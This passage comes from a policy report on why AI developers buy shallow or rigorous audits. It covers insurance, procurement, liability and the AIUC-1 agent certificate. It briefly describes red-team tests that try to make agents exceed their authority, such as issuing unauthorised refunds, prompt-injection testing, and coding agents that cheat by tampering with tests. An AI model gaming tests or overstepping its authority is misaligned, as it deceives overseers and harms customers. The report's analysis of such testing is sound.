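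The July bill's licensing rules put more of the pressure on the auditor. An IVO that sold a very large developer a superficial assessment for $20,000 would risk all of its future business for a small fee. If it thought the government was likely to find its mistakes, it would probably investigate further and charge more, and the developer would have to pay for rigour even if it did not want it.

Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would give the developer the strongest reason to pay for a rigorous audit. If the regulator rejected the $20,000 check, the developer would lose the $100 million release. But requiring approval would not be enough. After 1938, drug companies sent the FDA doctors' letters as evidence. The AI regulator would also have to decide what counts as good evidence, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment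 in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

The accord would be the easiest of these regimes to improve, because the six companies have already agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They could set a date for the first audit reports, publish each auditor's name, scope and main findings, and stop auditors from reviewing controls they helped to design. Any company that plans to pay for a serious audit has a reason to support these changes, because they would make it harder for a rival to claim the same credit with a $20,000 audit.

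## When customers, insurers and courts make a rigorous audit pay

Even without an approval agency, a developer may buy a rigorous audit if customers pay more for audited systems, insurers charge less to cover them, or courts make the developer pay for harm to outsiders. In the inequality *bH* + *R* > *C*, customers raise *R*, the extra profit from sales, and courts raise *b*, the developer's share of the harm. Insurers charge the developer every year for its share of possible harm, which makes that share harder to ignore.

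### How much has to change

In the earlier example, the rigorous audit cost $1.98 million more than the pass-fail check and prevented $10 million of expected harm. The developer would have borne only 10 percent of that harm, or $1 million, so it bought the pass-fail check. It would break even on the rigorous audit if its share were 19.8 percent. If courts raised its share to 30 percent, the audit would save it $3 million and leave it $1.02 million better off than the check would.

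Customers could also make a rigorous audit pay for itself. Suppose the developer's share of harm stays at 10 percent, but the audit brings in extra sales worth 1 percent of the release's value, or $1 million. The developer then gains $2 million in total, which is $20,000 more than the audit's extra cost.

A short delay can undo either result. The table shows what the developer gains or loses by choosing the rigorous audit:

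| | No delay | Delay costing $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bears 10% of harm | −$0.98 million | −$1.98 million |
| Developer bears 30% of harm | +$1.02 million | +$0.02 million |
| Developer bears 10% and gains $1 million from sales | +$0.02 million | −$0.98 million |
| Developer bears 30% and gains $1 million from sales | +$2.02 million | +$1.02 million |

At the rate Roodman and Bye measured, the price of a new model's abilities falls by about 1 percent a day, so a one-day delay could cost this developer $1 million.

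### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

Some companies are already paying for more than a SOC 2 report. AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025). Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that the standard has more than 50 controls, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. An accredited auditor writes the report and collects some of the evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and repeats them every quarter between annual audits.

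AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The audited company shows how it restricts the agent to approved tools, limits the size or number of transactions and records each action. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report lists what went wrong, what the company fixed and the results of the retest.

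The accounting firm KPMG (2026) ran more than 900 tests on an agent that interviews its staff. These included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. According to CFO Dive, the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. If the 900 tests were independent, then by the rule of three this result would rule out only serious failure rates above about 1 in 300.

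The voice company ElevenLabs faced more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Even if 5,000 independent runs produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,700. ElevenLabs's customers have more than three million agents. If each took one call a day, that rate would mean about 1,800 failures a day.

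KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certified companies. Lovable is one of the customers that left Delve after the accusations about Delve's SOC 2 reports. BlackLine, a financial software company, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC began offering AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The two cover different things, since a company with excellent general security can still sell an agent that gives refunds to the wrong people. The pairing could introduce AIUC-1 to many more buyers, because their purchasing departments already ask for SOC 2. But it may expose AIUC-1 to the fee pressure that has weakened some SOC 2 work.

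AIUC does not appear to publish prices. Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited as an auditor, says in *What is AIUC-1* that certification takes four to eight weeks. A job of that length probably costs more than the $20,000 check in the example but much less than the $2 million audit.

The certificate can save a company money even if it brings in no new customers. AIUC and Schellman, which sell the certification, say in Zeno.FM's podcast *AIUC-1* that a 100-page audit report replaces about 70 percent of the back-and-forth over customers' security questionnaires. A company that spends $1,000 of staff time on each of 300 questionnaires a year would then save $210,000 a year. But the saving depends on customers accepting the report, and a shallower report that they also accepted would save just as much.

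### What buyers can see

Buyers can confirm that some certificates exist. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* shows the AIUC-1 certificate of Ada, which sells customer-service agents. A buyer has to read the report behind the certificate to learn what it is worth.

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define an "AI agent". The company seeking the certificate chooses which agent, tools and data the audit covers. Zeltser advises buyers to check whether the audit covered the version they will use and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. They should also look closely at the safety and society sections, where a company can satisfy some requirements with documents alone.

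The company also chooses its auditor. More auditors are entering the market, including Sensiba, which received full accreditation in November (Sensiba 2026), and BSI, the British standards body (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). This should shorten the wait, but could also make it easier to find a lenient auditor, as with New York's emissions garages. AIUC limits this risk by doing the technical testing itself, so a company cannot avoid a hard test by changing auditors.

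AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess an agent after a material change, such as a new model, instruction or tool. A company that updates its agent every week could make a dozen changes between quarterly tests, so a buyer should ask what triggers an earlier test.

AIUC-1 seems closer to a demanding pass-fail check than to a rigorous audit. It is useful evidence that some buyers will reward better testing, but mostly testing for risks to themselves, such as an agent sending a bank's money to a fraudster. None of the certified companies named above is a leading developer of general-purpose models.

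### Public comparisons of models

Another way to inform customers is to test competing models and publish the results. A tester might find that one coding agent cheats in 1 percent of runs and another in 20 percent, for example by tampering with the tests their code is meant to pass.

When the tester publishes every developer's results, a developer can't make its product look better by withholding a bad one. Customers can also see how products differ, which they couldn't if the products all had identical certificates.

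AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Cheating rates are therefore useful to compare, though they will depend on the scenarios. A company choosing an agent to write software should give more weight to the rates in scenarios that resemble its own work than to the average.

Rankings could increase or reduce demand for rigorous audits. A developer with a bad score might pay for an investigation to find the cause and show customers that it has fixed the problem, while one with a good score might decide that its customers need no further reassurance. But a ranking based on agents' behaviour in tests does not show insurers whether a developer protects its models from theft or uses more dangerous ones internally.

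### Governments as customers

A government can ask for a rigorous audit when it buys AI, even if no law requires one for other sales. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits in public procurement, with especially strong requirements for health and defence. Unlike most small businesses, governments can afford experts to read the audit reports.

Suppose the developer in the example could make $8 million in profit from a government contract open only to companies with an AAL-2 audit. The developer would buy the $2 million audit if it had a good chance of winning the contract. If the tender required only "independent certification", the $20,000 check might qualify, and the government would then be rewarding companies for buying the cheapest pass.

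US agencies already have experience with this approach through FedRAMP, a programme that has generally required independent security assessments of cloud services that hold federal data. A similar rule for AI would be easier to introduce than a law covering every sale, but it wouldn't reach developers that don't want government work. Officials might also waive the requirement for a model they badly wanted, so the rule should specify who can grant exceptions and require them to publish their reasons.

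### How an audit can lower a premium

An insurer sets a premium by estimating the claims it will pay and adding an amount for its costs and profit. Suppose a $25 million policy has a 2 percent chance each year of paying out in full. The insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year and charges $650,000. If an audit helps the developer halve the risk, the insurer can halve the premium and save the developer $325,000 a year.

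That would pay for a $200,000 certificate but not for a $2 million audit. A developer would need to pay $3.96 million a year in premiums for halving them to save $1.98 million, and at these rates $3.96 million would buy about $152 million of cover. Premium discounts alone are therefore unlikely to pay for many rigorous audits while policies remain small.

An insurer has more influence if it refuses to cover anyone without an audit. If a customer also requires its suppliers to have insurance, the audit is worth the supplier's profit from the whole contract. ElevenLabs says certification allowed "leading insurers" to cover its agents for the first time. AIUC says it ties both the price and availability of insurance to audit results, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

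Other kinds of insurance show that premiums can lead customers to reduce their risks. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings who responded to rising premiums with improvements such as new roofs. Insurers that cover cyberattacks may also charge more to companies with poor security, or turn them away. But a roof is easy to inspect, and insurers have long records of storm damage. They have far less experience with AI agents, and find it harder to tell which precautions reduce claims.

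An audit can also reveal that a system is riskier than the insurer thought. A developer might then hide the report and apply to another insurer. To prevent this, insurers would have to ask for every recent audit and refuse to pay claims if the developer had concealed one.

### Who sells AI cover and who excludes it

The largest published limit for a single specialist policy appears to be Armilla's $25 million (FFNews, *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M*, 2026). *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, lists errors, hallucinations (false answers that a model makes up) and drift (a gradual change in a model's performance) among the risks covered.

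AgentInsured, an unsigned market guide, lists coverage of up to $9.25 million from Testudo. It also describes an HSB policy, launched in March 2026, that covers small businesses for injuries and property damage from their use of AI. Buyers with strong documentation can combine several insurers' policies to get $50 million or more. Some insurers are instead adding AI coverage to existing products. CFC, for example, has added it to its insurance for intellectual property disputes (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*).

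Many traditional insurers, by contrast, are moving to exclude AI from their policies. AgentInsured says AIG, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Chubb are filing such exclusions. A filing lets an insurer exclude AI, but the insurer may not do so for every customer, so a company has to check its own contract.

Audits can become more attractive when insurers exclude AI from their general policies. If a company's general policy covers AI at no extra charge, an audit may not save it anything. Once the insurer excludes AI, the company must bear the losses itself or buy separate cover from an insurer that may ask for an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow the exclusions that insurers have requested, and to require frontier developers that sell to governments to carry explicit AI cover. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which could gain customers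 from that requirement.

The usual argument for combining audits with insurance is that an insurer loses money if it passes a bad system. AIUC's founders make this argument in reply to the objection that the company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and does not carry the full risk. With a 15 percent commission, AIUC would earn $97,500 from the $650,000 premium, while the partner would bear most of a $25 million claim. AIUC could lose the partnership if it passed too many bad systems, but the partner has a stronger reason to check the tests.

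### Losses too large to pay

According to Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, the premise behind AIUC's latest funding round is a $20 coding agent causing $200 million of damage. A $25 million policy would cover one-eighth of that. Neely argues that "the premium becomes the audit", but an insurer could charge a very low premium for a system that is dangerous in ways the policy doesn't cover.

A developer also can't pay more in damages than it has, so it would bear only part of the cost of a large catastrophe. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and its model has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but even if courts held the developer liable for all of it, its expected payment would be only $10 million a year. An audit that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society and $5 million to the developer. The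 developer would buy the audit for $2 million but not for $20 million, even though $20 million is far less than the audit is worth to society. If the possible harm doubled to $1 trillion, the developer's expected payment would stay the same.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A $50 million policy would barely change it, since it would cover 0.01 percent of the harm in the example.

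Insurers also risk having many customers suffer accidents at the same time. Moreira Tomei and colleagues warn that companies in different industries often depend on the same AI models, so one fault could spread among them. If an insurer sold the $25 million policy to 1,000 companies and a shared fault led to full claims from 100 of them, it would owe $2.5 billion, nearly four times its yearly premiums. The insurer might therefore demand a rigorous audit of the shared model or refuse to cover it.

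Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest that large AI accidents might lead to a market in catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds could raise much more money than a single insurer can offer, and the investors would have a reason to want good audits. But the bond's terms have to define the disaster, and an AI accident could cause huge losses without meeting that definition.

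### Making developers pay for harm to outsiders

When a court orders a developer to compensate someone its system has injured, the developer pays for harm it could otherwise have ignored. In the example, its share depends on how often victims can trace the harm to its system and win in court. If victims can trace 60 percent of the harm and win compensation for half of that, the developer pays for 30 percent of the harm and buys the rigorous audit. If they can trace only 20 percent, its share falls to 10 percent and it goes back to buying the check. Tracing will often be hard, since criminals who use a model to plan a cyberattack have good reason to hide that they used it.

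The value of an audit also depends heavily on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful, so an audit helps mainly by preventing accidents. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so an audit may also help it win in court. Moreira Tomei and colleagues list uncertainty about these rules among the obstacles to pricing AI risk.

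A good audit report can also hurt the developer that buys it. Suppose an auditor warns that a model's safeguards against helping people make pathogens do not work, and the developer releases the model anyway. If someone then uses the model to cause an outbreak, the victims' lawyers will want to show the report to the court. This risk matters little to a developer that expects to fix whatever the auditor finds, but one that expects to ignore expensive advice may prefer a shallow audit that misses the problem. Courts could discourage shallow audits by treating a large developer's failure to get a rigorous one as evidence of carelessness.

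### When a cheap pass becomes a shield

A certificate could reduce a developer's liability without making its system any safer. Suppose the developer would normally bear 30 percent of the $10 million in expected harm, but courts accept the $20,000 check as strong proof of reasonable care, which reduces its share to 5 percent. The check saves the developer $2.5 million but prevents no harm. The rigorous audit would cost $1.98 million more than the check and save the developer only another $500,000. The threat of lawsuits therefore leads the developer to buy the check instead of the rigorous audit.

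At least one seller, CertifyAI, already advertises this benefit. Its *EU AI Act Compliant* lists "Legal Defense" among the reasons to buy a certificate. Certificates start at $99 a month and are based on some automated checks and a company's own answers to ten questions. There is no sign that a court has accepted one as a defence, or that many companies have bought one.

US courts have long been willing to hold companies liable even when they followed common industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held these owners liable. A court could similarly decide that an AI developer should have commissioned a deeper audit, even if all its competitors bought the cheap one.

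Legislators could weaken that protection by giving certified companies immunity from lawsuits. If they want to reward audits, they should limit any legal defence to dangers that the auditor investigated properly, in the version of the system that caused the harm. A clean report on privacy should not protect a developer in a case about a cyberattack. A developer should also lose the defence if it ignored the auditor's warnings.

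### Suing the auditor

Liability can also make auditors more careful. In the earlier example, an auditor with a 5 percent chance of being exposed expected to lose $1.5 million by giving a false pass to keep a $2 million client. If victims could also win $20 million from the auditor, the expected loss would rise to $2.5 million, more than the client is worth.

But people who never hired the auditor may have trouble suing it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on an accounting firm's certificate for a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court rejected the lender's claim for ordinary negligence because a single mistake could expose auditors to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. The court still allowed claims for fraud. Many US courts have since allowed negligence claims from a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on its work.

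A hospital that received an AI audit before buying a chatbot might belong to such a group. Someone who fell ill because a stranger misused the same model would not have relied on the audit and would probably need a different legal argument. A public seal may create wider duties than a confidential report. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a shopper who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher whose Good Housekeeping seal endorsed them.

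Unlimited liability could drive good auditors out of the market. METR's total spending in 2025 would not have covered the damages from even a moderately large accident. Auditors could buy insurance, but they would pass the cost on to developers. Contracts that cap an auditor's liability at its fee, however, would leave the auditor with little to lose. A cap of perhaps ten times the fee, with no cap for fraud, would be a reasonable compromise.

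Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditing if auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which victims cannot recover damages from anyone. Legal protection with this condition could cover an auditor that missed a fault despite careful work, while still letting victims sue one that sold a pass without running the tests.
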